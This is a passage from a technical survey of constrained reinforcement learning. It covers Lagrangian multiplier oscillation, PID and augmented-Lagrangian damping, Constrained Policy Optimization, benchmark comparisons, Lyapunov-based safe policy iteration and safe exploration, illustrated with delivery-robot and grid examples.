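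Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show how much the average and the individual policies can differ. In their example, a robot moves between a hub and two sites. From the hub it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the hub. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the hub. The robot solves the problem if it chooses between its two available moves with equal probability at every step, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

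The designer can express the minimum times as cost limits by assigning a cost of −1 to each step at a site and setting the limit at −⅓. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ then act as rewards for each step at the two sites, while each step at the hub earns a reward of 1.

If both payments are below 1, the robot does best by returning to the hub as often as it can, but it then spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the sites. If the higher payment is above 1, the robot never needs to leave the site that offers it. If one payment is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the robot has no reason to visit the lower-paying site. The right policy is optimal only when both payments are exactly 1, but then every step earns 1 wherever the robot is, so all policies tie. Therefore, no fixed pair of weights makes the right policy the only optimal one.

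Adjusting the multipliers during training makes the robot switch between wrong policies. In one run, the multipliers changed every ten steps, and at the first site the robot alternated between always leaving and always staying. It spent the required third of its time there on average over the whole run, but not in any ten-step period.

The policy switched more slowly when the robot learned by small gradient steps. The first site's multiplier passed 1 at about period 382,000, but the policy did not switch until about period 390,000 because the robot had to relearn what to do. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger. An operator who stopped training at any point in this cycle would probably get a robot that neglects at least one site.

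### Averaging past policies

The simplest remedy in theory is to save every policy produced during training and pick one at random. For the delivery robot's cycle, this gives the fast route with probability ⅓, the same probability as in the best lottery.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that drawing a policy at random requires storing all the policies, and that the limit holds only on average over the draws. The policy the operator draws may far exceed the limit. In the monitoring problem, the robot also has to keep drawing new policies, since a single draw could leave it at one site permanently. Averaging the networks' weights would save storage, but the resulting network generally doesn't behave like the average of the policies.

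### Updating the multiplier in use

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose adding the multiplier λ to the state that the policy receives. During training, they sample many values of λ and train one network to maximise r − λc for each. In use, the robot keeps updating λ from the costs it records and acts on the current value. The network already encodes a policy for every multiplier, so the robot can switch policies without retraining.

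In a test of this method, a simulated robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The long-run averages provably meet their limits with probability 1 if some policy meets them with room to spare, if the recorded costs are bounded and unbiased, and if the agent always maximises the Lagrangian.

Any finite stretch of a run can still exceed the limit. The delivery robot, for example, would still cycle predictably through one fast day and two slow ones. A period with few near-collisions also lowers the multiplier, which encourages the robot to take more risks, although the multiplier cannot fall below zero, so there is a limit to how much a safe period can offset later risk. Letting good periods make up for bad ones is reasonable for battery use but harder to defend for injuries.

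The robot also needs a working cost sensor for as long as it operates. Its behaviour on one day depends on costs from earlier days, so a tester can't treat the days as independent episodes. The test has to cover the policy and the update rule together, over long runs.

### Methods whose last policy converges

Another approach removes the ties that cause the switching. The program adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, namely τ times the entropy of the action probabilities, where entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely. For any fixed multiplier there is then only one best policy, and it changes smoothly as the multiplier changes. For a single decision, like the delivery robot's, the best probability of each choice is proportional to:

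exp((reward − λ × cost) / τ)

With τ = 1, the robot's average cost equals its limit of 2 when λ is about 1.56. The robot then goes fast on 33.6% of days, goes slow on 65.6% and stays home on 0.8%. Its average reward is about 7.30, compared with 7.33 for the best lottery. The final policy is close to that lottery, so the operator can deploy it directly.

Lu and colleagues use this bonus and also shrink the multiplier slightly at each update. With shrinkage of strength μ, the multiplier λ stops changing when the cost exceeds the limit by μλ. Like the penalty on multipliers in the previous section, the shrinkage adds stability but loosens the limit, so both τ and μ have to be small for an accurate answer. On a problem with one state and two actions, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while theirs converged to the best return without exceeding the limit.

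They prove that the number of policy updates needed to get within ε of the best return and of the limit grows roughly as 1/ε⁵, or 1/ε^3.5 if training starts with a good solution for the first multiplier. Halving ε therefore takes 32 times as many updates in the first case and about 11 times as many in the second. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, which covers tasks with a fixed number of steps, gives a rate of 1/ε¹⁰, so halving ε takes 1,024 times as many. Solving the problem accurately for each multiplier before changing it lowers the rate to about 1/ε². These rates do not include the episodes an agent needs to estimate each update from experience.

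Several earlier proofs assumed that an episode could start in any state, which is false for a robot that leaves the same depot every morning. Lu and colleagues do not need this assumption. Other proofs cover only one constraint, including those for two algorithms that *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes. The theory is improving quickly, but its strongest results are still for problems with finitely many states or for simple policies, and most deep reinforcement learning has neither.

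### Damping the oscillation

Even without ties, the multiplier tends to overshoot. Let e be the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit and λ* the multiplier that would hold it steady. Suppose that learning lowers the cost at a rate of k(λ − λ*), and the multiplier rises at a rate of ηe. Then:

e″ = −kηe

This is the equation of a weight bouncing on a spring without friction. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. By then the multiplier is too high, so the cost falls too far and the cycle continues. If λ starts at 0 and the cost starts at the limit, the cost peaks at λ*√(k/η) above the limit in each cycle, and a full cycle takes 2π/√(kη). Making η four times as large halves both the peak violation and the cycle time.

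Real training usually has some damping, but Stooke and colleagues still saw oscillation or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. With a simulated four-legged robot, increasing η made the cycles smaller and shorter and eventually removed them, but the robot also earned less reward. In a similar task, a high η made the multiplier swing between extremes, which interrupted the agent as it learned to collect reward.

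Control engineers call the standard update integral control, because the multiplier adds up past errors. Stooke and colleagues turn it into a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller by adding two terms:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I I + K_D max(0, change in cost))

Here I is the running total of the excess, with a floor at zero. The proportional term, K_P e, responds at once to the current excess and stops responding when the excess ends. In the spring equation it acts as friction:

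e″ = −kK_P e′ − kK_I e

The derivative term responds to rising costs before they reach the limit. In the paper's tests, proportional control removed most of the oscillation while keeping returns high over a wide range of settings, and derivative control prevented overshoot. The bound on total excess still applies, with I in place of λ/η.

An augmented Lagrangian gets a similar effect by subtracting an extra penalty, (κ/2) max(0, e)², from the objective. When the cost is above the limit, the policy learns as if the multiplier were λ + κe. The penalty is zero when the cost is within the limit, so it does not change the solution of the constrained problem. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adjusts κ to how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy. It increases κ when the response is weak, because the policy then has to change a lot to get back within the limit, and uses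 a smaller κ when the response is strong, to avoid overshooting.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a running estimate of other influences on the cost, such as noise or the agent's own learning. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to d, deliberately tolerating some violations early on. On a task where a simulated car pushes an object, the share of training spent in violation was 68% with the standard update, 62% with PID control and 42% with the new method. The benefit depends on the learning algorithm. For one algorithm on a racing-car task, the corresponding figures were 75%, 73% and 71%.

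The entropy bonus smooths how the policy responds to the multiplier, but the multiplier can still change abruptly when the policy changes. To avoid the "bang-bang" jumps described in the previous section, Yu and colleagues run a short numerical search at each update to find a smoother response for the multiplier. Their method met the average cost limit in all six of their test settings.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

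At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) searches a trust region, which is the set of policies close to the current one. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. CPO does not carry a multiplier from one update to the next.

CPO needs the trust region because it has to predict the cost of a policy that the agent has not yet tried. The exact change in cost from π to a new policy π′ is:

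J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

A_c(s, a) is the extra future cost of taking action a in state s, compared with following π from there. The average is over the states and actions of π′, but the agent has no data from π′. CPO uses the states that π visited instead, which is accurate only if the two policies behave similarly. When the current policy is over the limit, CPO concentrates on lowering the cost.

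In theory, this keeps every policy close to the limit, a stronger property than a safe average. But CPO solves the problem at each update only approximately, and Belouadah and colleagues note that such methods need a lot of computation and are sensitive to approximation errors. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) tries to make training more stable by moving towards the feasible policies in small steps rather than in one update.

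### Benchmark results

In the 2019 Safety Gym comparison, simple Lagrangian methods performed as well as CPO or better. A later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. In that benchmark, methods like CPO kept high rewards but had trouble staying safe with more complex robots.

Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs each. They averaged the results over the last 100 epochs (rounds of data collection and learning), leaving out the highest and lowest quarters. Each cell shows the return, followed by the cost:

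| Task | Standard Lagrangian | PID | Augmented Lagrangian | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goal | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 23.1 / 24.3 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 23.8 / 23.7 |
| Simple robot, press buttons | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 9.0 / 25.2 | 7.0 / 25.0 | 10.2 / 24.4 |
| Car, reach goal | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.0 / 25.0 | 26.7 / 27.4 | 27.1 / 24.0 |
| Hopper, run | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,230 / 23.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 1,692 / 7.1 |
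| Ant, run | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 2,961 / 24.5 | 3,056 / 19.6 | 3,232 / 24.5 |

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, but it did not always earn the highest reward. On a running task with the HalfCheetah robot, PID control earned 2,798 at a cost of 24.2, while CSPO earned 2,008. Belouadah and colleagues also chose CSPO's main setting separately for navigation and running tasks, so part of its advantage may come from tuning.

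Spoor and colleagues got very different results from some of the same algorithms. On the simple robot's goal task, with a cost limit of 25, their PID controller earned a reward of 24.7, almost four times the table's figure, but had a cost of 30.8. For the hopper, the standard Lagrangian method earned 1,683 at a cost of 24.5, compared with a reward of 607 in the table. Both groups used OmniSafe's implementations, so the choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method.

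On eight tasks with two limits each, Spoor and colleagues found that the standard method's average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of 16 cases, never by more than 3 units. The average cost of their PID controller, which had no derivative term, exceeded the limit in 7 cases. In its worst case, the average cost was 27.5 and the limit was 10.

The bound on total excess suggests a reason. The standard method had a step size of 0.035, so about 29 units of excess are enough to raise its multiplier by 1. The controller's integral gain was only 0.0001, so the same increase takes 10,000 units. If the multiplier changes once per epoch, the robot has to exceed its limit by an average of 5.7 over all 1,750 epochs of a run to raise the multiplier by 1. The proportional gain was also 0.0001, too small to help. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one set of gains, so their results do not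 show that PID control is worse in general.

Success on an easy task may not carry over to a harder one. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) trained agents to cross one, two or three rooms while avoiding costly areas, with ten runs for each method. In one room, PID methods reached the goal safely in over 80% of episodes by the end of training. With more rooms, only the paper's own method did so consistently, in over 60% of episodes with two rooms and over 30% with three. Some agents avoided the costly areas so strongly that they got stuck in corners. Girstl and colleagues tuned their own method but left most of the others at their default settings, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

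### Signs of failure in training curves

In a successful run, the cost settles at or below the limit and the multiplier levels off. If both keep rising and falling, and the multiplier peaks as the cost comes back down to the limit, the cause is probably slow integral control. Adding a proportional term is a sensible first step. If the multiplier stays near one value while the policy jumps between two kinds of behaviour, as in the monitoring problem, the cause is probably a tie between them. Training for longer then only changes which wrong policy the run ends with.

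Published plots often average several runs, which can hide these patterns. Ten runs that oscillate at different times can have an almost flat average. Spoor and colleagues warn that a method with a safe average can still produce individual runs that violate the limit. The operator should plot each run separately, particularly the one that produced the policy to deploy.

If a multiplier rises steadily while the cost stays above the limit, the problem may be infeasible, or the policy may be learning too slowly. If the multiplier then stops rising while the cost is still too high, it has probably reached a cap.

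A high multiplier with a very low cost and a poor reward suggests that the agent has overreacted to earlier violations. Recovery can be slow because the multiplier usually rises faster than it falls. With a limit of 25 and costs of up to 1,000 per episode, it takes 39 zero-cost episodes to undo the increase from one episode at the maximum cost. An agent that stops exploring during this time may never find a safe and rewarding route.

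The average cost also doesn't distinguish brief violations from prolonged ones. Belouadah and colleagues measure the share of epochs above the limit, ignoring the first 30% of training, and the number of epochs the agent takes to return within the limit. A run that exceeds the limit in every other epoch and one that exceeds it for 500 epochs in a row may have the same share of violations, but their recovery times are 1 and 500 epochs.

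## Keeping every policy within the limit with Lyapunov functions

The Lyapunov method of Chow and colleagues is meant to keep every policy within the limit, whereas training with multipliers may keep only the average cost within it. The method starts from a feasible baseline policy and accepts a change only if it passes a check in every state. Chow and colleagues prove that, when the environment is known, each new policy is feasible and at least as good as the one before. The proof no longer applies as stated when neural networks estimate the quantities in the check.

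### The inequality

Suppose every episode starts in the same state s₀ and ends after at most N steps. A Lyapunov function L(s) assigns each state a number that is zero or positive, with 0 for the state that ends the episode. (It depends only on the state and is unrelated to the Lagrangian L(π, λ).) A policy π passes the check if L(s₀) ≤ d and, in every state s:

Σ π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) L(s′) ] ≤ L(s)

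The left side is the expected cost of the current step plus the expected value of L at the next state. This is the toll check from the first section, except that the next town is random.

At the start, the inequality gives L(s₀) ≥ E[c₀] + E[L(s₁)]. At the next state it gives E[L(s₁)] ≥ E[c₁] + E[L(s₂)]. Substituting one into the other gives L(s₀) ≥ E[c₀ + c₁] + E[L(s₂)]. After N steps the episode is over and the last term is zero, so:

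d ≥ L(s₀) ≥ E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{N−1}] = J_c(π)

Every policy that passes the check is therefore feasible, regardless of which rewards it was optimized for or how the agent found it. The same argument shows that the expected remaining cost from any state s is at most L(s). With discounted costs, γ multiplies L(s′). If the starting state is random, the average of L over the starting states must be at most d. The proof covers only expected cost.

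Every feasible policy passes the check for at least one function, its own expected remaining cost, which satisfies the inequality with equality. But the designer has to choose L before knowing which policy is best.

### An allowance for each state

The baseline's expected remaining cost is a valid choice of L, but a wasteful one. If the baseline costs 3 and the limit is 5, then L(s₀) = 3, and no policy that passes the check can cost more than 3. Chow and colleagues use up the difference by adding an allowance ε(s) ≥ 0 for each visit to state s:

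L(s) = the baseline's expected total of c + ε from s to the end of the episode

The baseline policy π_B now passes the check in state s by a margin of ε(s). To keep L(s₀) within the limit d, the allowances ε(s) over the states π_B visits in an episode can add up to at most d − J_c(π_B) on average.

Many sets of allowances satisfy this condition. Chow and colleagues choose the one with the largest sum, because larger allowances let more policies pass and so give the best policy a better chance of being among them. If n(s) is the baseline's expected number of visits to s, the allowances solve a linear program:

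maximise Σ ε(s) over all ε ≥ 0
subject to Σ n(s) ε(s) ≤ d − J_c(π_B)

An allowance in a rarely visited state uses up little of the limit, so the solution gives everything to the state the baseline visits least. Suppose 2 units are spare and the least-visited state is an alley that the baseline passes through once in 100 episodes. The alley then gets an allowance of 200 and every other state gets nothing. This maximises the sum, but it gives the robot freedom where it hardly ever goes. If the baseline never visits some state, the program has no finite solution.

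The alternative is to use the same allowance in every state:

ε = (d − J_c(π_B)) / (the baseline's expected number of steps)

With a baseline cost of 3, a limit of 5 and 10 expected steps, the allowance is 0.2 per step. For discounted costs, the allowance is (1 − γ)(d − J_c(π_B)), which is 0.02 when γ = 0.99 and the baseline cost is 2 below the limit.

To see what an allowance permits, let Q_L(s, a) be the Lyapunov value of an action, meaning its cost plus the expected value of L at the next state. Because the baseline passes with exactly ε to spare, the check becomes:

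Σ (π(a | s) − π_B(a | s)) Q_L(s, a) ≤ ε

Suppose the baseline always waits for the green light at a crossing, and crossing on red has a Lyapunov value 4 higher than waiting. If the robot crosses on red with probability p, the average Lyapunov value rises by 4p. The increase can be at most 0.2, so p can be at most 0.05.

A policy can take risky actions more often if it sometimes takes actions safer than the baseline's. Suppose the robot can also use a footbridge, which has a Lyapunov value 1 lower than waiting. If it takes the bridge whenever it doesn't cross on red, the condition is 4p − (1 − p) ≤ 0.2, so it may cross on red up to 24% of the time. If a policy uses the whole allowance in every state, its expected cost is exactly 5.

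### Safe policy iteration

For a known environment, Chow and colleagues turn the check into an algorithm that repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the current policy's expected remaining cost from each state and build L from it.
2. Calculate its expected remaining reward from each state.
3. In each state, find the action probabilities with the highest expected reward among those that pass the check, assuming the robot returns to the current policy after one step.
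4. Make the result the new baseline.

Step 3 solves a small linear program for each state. The program always has a solution because the current policy passes its own check. The new policy also passes this check, so it is feasible.

The new policy's return is also at least as high as the old policy's from every state. The old action probabilities were among the options in step 3, so following the new policy for one step and then the old one can't lower the return. By the same reasoning, neither can following the new policy for two steps or for the whole episode.

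Neither result implies that the algorithm finds the best policy. Suppose a robot makes two deliveries in each episode. It can make each one carefully, with no reward and no cost, or hurry, which has a cost of 1. Hurrying earns a reward of 1 on the first delivery and 10 on the second. If the total cost is limited to 1, the best plan is to hurry only on the second delivery, for a reward of 10.

If the baseline is always careful, the constant allowance is ½ per delivery. The robot can then hurry on each delivery with probability ½, which earns 5.5 and uses up the limit. In the next round the allowance is zero. To earn more, the robot would have to hurry less on the first delivery and more on the second. The check on the second delivery forbids this, so the robot stays at 5.5. The check compares the new policy with the current one in that state alone, so hurrying less on the first delivery can't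 offset hurrying more on the second.

The linear program for the allowances doesn't solve this problem. The baseline visits both states once per episode, so the program may give the whole allowance to either one. The robot's reward is 10 if the allowance goes to the second delivery and 1 if it goes to the first. By contrast, any multiplier between 1 and 10 makes the robot hurry only on the second delivery, because it weights cost equally in both states.

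### How close the baseline has to be

Chow and colleagues do prove that the best policy passes the check if the baseline is close enough to it. They measure closeness in each state by half the sum of the differences in action probabilities, which is 0 for identical choices and 1 for choices with no action in common. If no step costs more than c_max, this distance must satisfy, in every state:

distance ≤ (d − J_c(π_B)) / (2N² c_max)

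For the baseline with a cost of 3, a limit of 5, 10 steps and costs of at most 1 per step, the distance can be at most 0.01. A deterministic baseline that differs from a deterministic best policy in only one state has a distance of 1 there, which is 100 times the maximum. For episodes of up to 200 steps, the distance must be below 0.0001 even if the baseline has no cost.

The theorem also restricts the distance based on the highest expected cost any policy can incur. If some policy could incur c_max at every step for N steps, the permitted distance would be zero, so the baseline would already have to be optimal.

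The condition is also hard to check because it requires estimating the distance to an unknown policy, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. They say their algorithms are not guaranteed to be optimal but often come close in practice. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so safe policy iteration may find the best policy even when the condition fails.

In a known environment, the linear program over occupancy measures finds the best policy without a baseline. Chow and colleagues expect their algorithm to need less computation than this program on large problems. More importantly, a learning agent can estimate everything in the algorithm's check from experience, and the intermediate policies are safe to use if the estimates are right.

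### The grid experiment

In 2018, Chow and colleagues tested their algorithms on a 25 × 25 grid. A simulated vehicle had to cross the grid to a destination in as few moves as possible, up to a maximum of 200. Each move used one unit of fuel, reaching the destination earned 1,000, and each step on an obstacle added 1 to the safety cost, which had a limit of 5. On 5% of moves, the vehicle went to a random neighbouring square instead of the one it had chosen. The researchers varied the share of squares with obstacles from 0 to 50% and averaged the results over 20 trials.

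In the first experiment, the algorithms had the exact transition probabilities and a baseline with the lowest possible cost. Safe policy iteration stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density. Safe value iteration, a variant that updates its reward estimates without fully evaluating each policy, also stayed within the limit but earned less as obstacles became denser. A Lagrangian method was close to optimal in most settings but exceeded the limit on crowded grids, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

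Some simpler methods stayed feasible but hardly improved on the baseline. One divides the limit by the maximum number of steps and caps the expected cost of each next step at that amount. With a limit of 5 and a maximum of 200 steps, the cap is 0.025. A vehicle could then never cross a solid row of obstacles, although the limit allows five steps on obstacles in total. The Lyapunov check avoids this problem when the baseline crosses the row, because L is high enough there to cover the cost.

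### Estimates in place of exact values

For environments that are unknown or have too many states to list, Chow and colleagues train neural networks to predict the future reward, the future cost and the number of steps left. They calculate a constant allowance from the last two predictions, solve the small linear program for a batch of recorded states, and train a policy network to imitate the solutions. Their two algorithms that work this way, safe DQN and safe DPI, differ mainly in how they estimate future reward.

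A prediction error can let a policy exceed the limit. Suppose the baseline's cost is 3, but the network predicts 2. With a limit of 5 and 10 steps, the per-step allowance becomes 0.3 instead of 0.2. A policy that uses all of it can have a cost of 3 + 10 × 0.3 = 6, even if everything else is exact. Errors in the policy network can also invalidate the guarantee, since the proof requires the inequality to hold in every state the agent can reach, including states that weren't in any batch.

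If the policy breaks the inequality by at most e in each state, each substitution in the proof adds at most e, so the expected cost is at most L(s₀) plus e times the expected number of steps. With a limit of 5, an error of 0.01 per step over 200 steps could raise the expected cost to 7. A designer who knew e could lower the limit to compensate, but ordinary training data can't establish e, just as it can't establish the ceilings on reward.

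In the learning experiments on the grid, the agent received either its position or an image of the whole map, with a limit of 1 or 5. Training started from a random policy instead of a feasible one, so these experiments didn't test whether the method is safe from the first episode. Chow and colleagues report that once their algorithms had found a safe policy, all later policies were safe, and that rewards were sometimes close to those of unconstrained agents. Lagrangian agents often earned less and exceeded the limit more. The researchers had chosen these agents' multipliers by an extensive search, but agents that learned their multipliers did no better.

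Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, later found less favourable results on a similar grid, where safe DQN reached a safe policy only at the end of training. They point out that safe DQN needs a feasible starting policy, which designers of complex systems often don't have. Their own method adds a memory of past observations and a group of networks that predict the probability of a violation. It takes the action with the lowest predicted probability and uncertainty. This method met the limit from the early episodes, while the two Lagrangian methods in the same test never became safe.

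This result doesn't contradict the proof for safe policy iteration, because the proof assumes exact values and a feasible start. But it suggests that the pattern Chow and colleagues observed, where all later policies stayed safe once one was safe, depends on the details of training. Jeddi and colleagues were testing a competing method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Continuous actions

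A motor's torque can take infinitely many values, so the algorithm can't list the actions and solve a small linear program. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) proposes two solutions.

One is to correct each action just before the robot carries it out. The policy network proposes an action a, and a final layer changes it as little as possible to satisfy an approximate version of the check. Let a_B be the baseline's action, and let g be the rate at which the estimated Lyapunov value rises as the action moves away from a_B. The layer requires g·(a − a_B) ≤ ε. If the proposed action breaks this condition, the layer replaces it with:

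a − g × (g·(a − a_B) − ε) / (g·g)

(The paper prints a plus sign in place of the first minus, which would make the violation worse.) Suppose the baseline drives at 1 metre per second, the network proposes 2, the Lyapunov value rises by 0.5 for each extra metre per second, and the allowance is 0.2. The layer lowers the speed to 1.4.

The approximation treats the Lyapunov value as linear. If the true value is 0.25 times the square of the speed, its slope at 1 metre per second is also 0.5, but increasing the speed from 1 to 1.4 raises the value by 0.24, which is more than the allowance. This error tends to grow as the new action gets further from the baseline's.

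The other approach adjusts the network's weights and replaces the checks in individual states with one average over sampled states. With a constant allowance, this average is the same constraint that Constrained Policy Optimization uses, and it also requires the new policy to stay close to the old one. Averaging gives up the proof for each state, since small reductions in other states can offset a large rise in one. Averaging also has an advantage that the paper doesn't discuss. In the example with two deliveries, it would let the robot hurry less on the first and more on the second, which the separate checks forbid.

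Chow and colleagues say that both approaches keep every intermediate policy safe, "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation". They provide two precautions against those errors. If a policy exceeds the limit, the next update aims only to reduce cost. The designer can also train with a lower limit, for example 45 instead of 50.

They tested the methods on four simulated tasks, each with two standard learning algorithms and ten runs. In one task, a two-legged running robot could exceed a speed threshold on at most 50 of 200 steps. The Lyapunov methods soon brought the cost below the limit, which suggests that some early policies were above it. The Lagrangian method's cost hovered around the limit. In six of the eight combinations of task and algorithm, the Lagrangian method either earned much less reward than one of the Lyapunov methods or exceeded the limit during training. The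 two exceptions were on a task of running in a circle. With one algorithm, the Lagrangian method earned much more reward there but violated the limit more often, and with the other it matched the Lyapunov methods fairly closely on both reward and violations. Correcting actions often led to faster learning and fewer violations than adjusting weights.

In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in an office building. The cost measured how fast it was moving when it hit something. All the methods, including the Lyapunov ones, ended training above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, noise and a limit that was too strict. The Lyapunov methods still reached the goal within the collision limit more often than the others, including in a larger building with more distant goals. The researchers then ran one of the trained policies on a real robot, which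 drove about 500 metres through an office and avoided people and furniture. When it couldn't find a clear path, it sometimes stopped instead of squeezing past an obstacle. It also wobbled because its wheels slipped on the floor, an effect the simulation had not included.

### Certificates of stability

Researchers use other Lyapunov functions, such as Perkins and Barto's energy function, to prove that a system settles at a target or can return to a safe region. Chow and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Berkenkamp and others that uses a Lyapunov function to ensure that an exploring agent can return to a region from which it can reach its target.

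Neither stability nor a limit on cost implies the other. A drone may always return to hovering at the right spot and still hit a wall on the way. A cart that rocks back and forth forever in an empty room does no harm, so it can stay within a cost limit without ever settling.

The two properties are linked if the cost is the squared distance from the target. If the expected total over an endless run is finite, the expected squared distance must shrink to zero, since otherwise the total would grow without bound. A Lyapunov function that bounds this total therefore also proves stability. With discounting, a finite total no longer implies stability. At γ = 0.99, a robot that stays one metre from its target forever has a total cost of 100.

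Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to certify stability from a limited number of recorded runs, without a model of the system. Instead of checking every state, they average over M runs of T steps:

average of [ L(next state) − L(state) + α × (squared distance from target) ] ≤ −ε

Here α and ε are small positive numbers, and the squared distance has a cap. If the data satisfy this inequality and the runs are long enough, the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the system is stable, and this bound rises with M and T. The theorem also assumes that the system approaches a single long-run distribution of states at some minimum speed.

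However, no data can satisfy both conditions. Let B be the theorem's upper bound on L. When we sum the changes in L over a run of T steps, all the values cancel except the first and the last, so L can fall by at most B in total, or an average of B/T per step. The margin ε therefore can't be more than B/T. But the condition on the length of the runs requires ε to be more than B/T^(1−κ), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that describes how slowly the system settles. B/T^(1−κ) is at least B/T, so the theorem as stated can't certify any system. The settings in the paper's own test would require runs of more than 150,000 steps, but the training runs had 250.

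The test is better evidence for the training method. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart and bring the cart to a target position. The new algorithm did both from several starting positions, while a standard algorithm left the cart away from the target and the pole swinging.

*LC-SAC* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) calculates a Lyapunov function instead of learning one. It fits a linear model to recorded flights of a simulated drone, or runs of a cart with a pole, then solves a standard equation from control theory to get a function V that should fall as the system approaches its target. During training, a multiplier penalises actions that the model predicts would raise V, with the penalty based on the worst quarter of each batch.

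Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge that their stability result covers only the linear model, and that extending it to the real system would require analyzing the model's errors. Those errors may be large. The fitted models for the cart and the three-dimensional drone were unstable without control, so the researchers scaled them down before calculating V. The certificate therefore applies to models that fit the data less closely. In their experiments, they also required only that V not increase, which doesn't in general guarantee convergence to the target, although they say it does. For example, a frictionless pendulum swings forever without its energy increasing.

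The constraint made training more reliable on some tasks. On the cart, ordinary training averaged a reward of 106 over five runs, with one run as low as 1.7. Penalising the average increase in V raised the average reward to 132 with almost no variation between runs, while targeting the worst quarter gave 110 and still had one failed run. When the drones had to follow a moving path, the constrained methods earned 4% to 15% less reward than ordinary training. Adding V to the reward instead of using a constraint worked on the cart but cut the reward by more than 90% on both three-dimensional drone tasks.

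In *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, Han, Kim and Lee (2026) use a Lyapunov function to keep an agent close to the situations in its training data, a fixed set of recordings. Before acting, the agent simulates several possible runs and looks for one in which even the least familiar moment is well covered by the recordings. It then uses part of that run as a prompt to guide its behaviour, with no further training.

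They tested this on 12 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with an agent that had already learned from recorded costs. The agent stayed within the cost limit on 3 tasks without the added prompts and on 9 with them, and its average reward was nearly the same. On one of the tasks where it still failed, the prompts raised the cost.

The method bases its protected region on how often the recordings visit each state, not on an explicit cost limit. Han, Kim and Lee explain that it works without cost signals because the demonstrations come from experts who avoid hazards, so the states visited often are mostly safe. If the recordings contained many collisions, dangerous states would also be visited often, and the method could steer the robot into them.

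## Learning an unknown environment without exceeding the limit

The Lyapunov method starts from a policy already known to be feasible. Other methods that keep an agent within its limit from the first episode also need prior knowledge, such as a safe policy or a rough model of the system. An agent without such knowledge can still learn to be safe, but it may do harm while learning, and the theory can only bound how much.

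### The first trial

Suppose the delivery robot arrives in a new city and must choose between two roads that look the same. One has an expected cost of 10, the other has an expected cost of 0, and the limit is 2. However the robot chooses, it takes one of the roads with a probability of at least ½. If that road is the one with cost 10, the expected cost on the first day is at least 5, which is above the limit. No algorithm can prevent this, because the robot can't tell the roads apart until it has tried one. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* describes this problem as a limitation of the constrained model with exploration, not of any particular algorithm.

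Suppose the robot can stay home at no cost and knows that no road has an expected cost above 10. It can take an unknown road with probability 0.2 and stay home otherwise. Even if the road is as bad as possible, the expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is within the limit, and the robot learns something about the road on about one day in five.

### How violations cancel

Researchers judge a learning agent by two totals over K episodes. Regret is the reward it loses compared with the best feasible policy, which earns R(d). Cumulative violation is the amount by which its policies exceed the limit, and it has two versions:

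regret = Σ (R(d) − J_r(πₖ))
signed violation = Σ (J_c(πₖ) − d)
positive violation = Σ max(0, J_c(πₖ) − d)

Suppose the limit is 5 and the policies in two episodes have expected costs of 8 and 2. The first is 3 over the limit and the second is 3 under, so the signed violation is 0 and the positive violation is 3. If the agent alternates between these policies for 1,000 episodes in total, the signed violation is still 0, but the positive violation is 1,500.

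Regret can cancel too, because an unsafe policy may earn more than the best feasible one. In the delivery robot's cycle of one fast day and two slow ones, the fast day earns 2⅔ more than the best lottery and each slow day earns 1⅓ less. Total regret and total signed violation are therefore both zero after every cycle, although the robot follows an unsafe policy every third day.

This also happens in experiments. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* compared a standard primal-dual method with its own on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The standard method kept exceeding the limit throughout the run, although it scored better on the signed measures. Raising its learning rate made it oscillate faster but did not make the oscillations smaller. The spring equation from the section on training predicts this, because the method uses the same rate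 for the policy and the multiplier, and raising both by the same factor shortens the cycle without changing its peak.

### Optimism about reward and cost

An agent that always follows its current best guess may never try the action that would prove it wrong. The usual remedy is optimism, and *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* extends it to problems with limits. Before each episode, its main algorithm does the following:

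1. For every state, action and step of the episode, it averages the recorded rewards and costs and counts which states came next.
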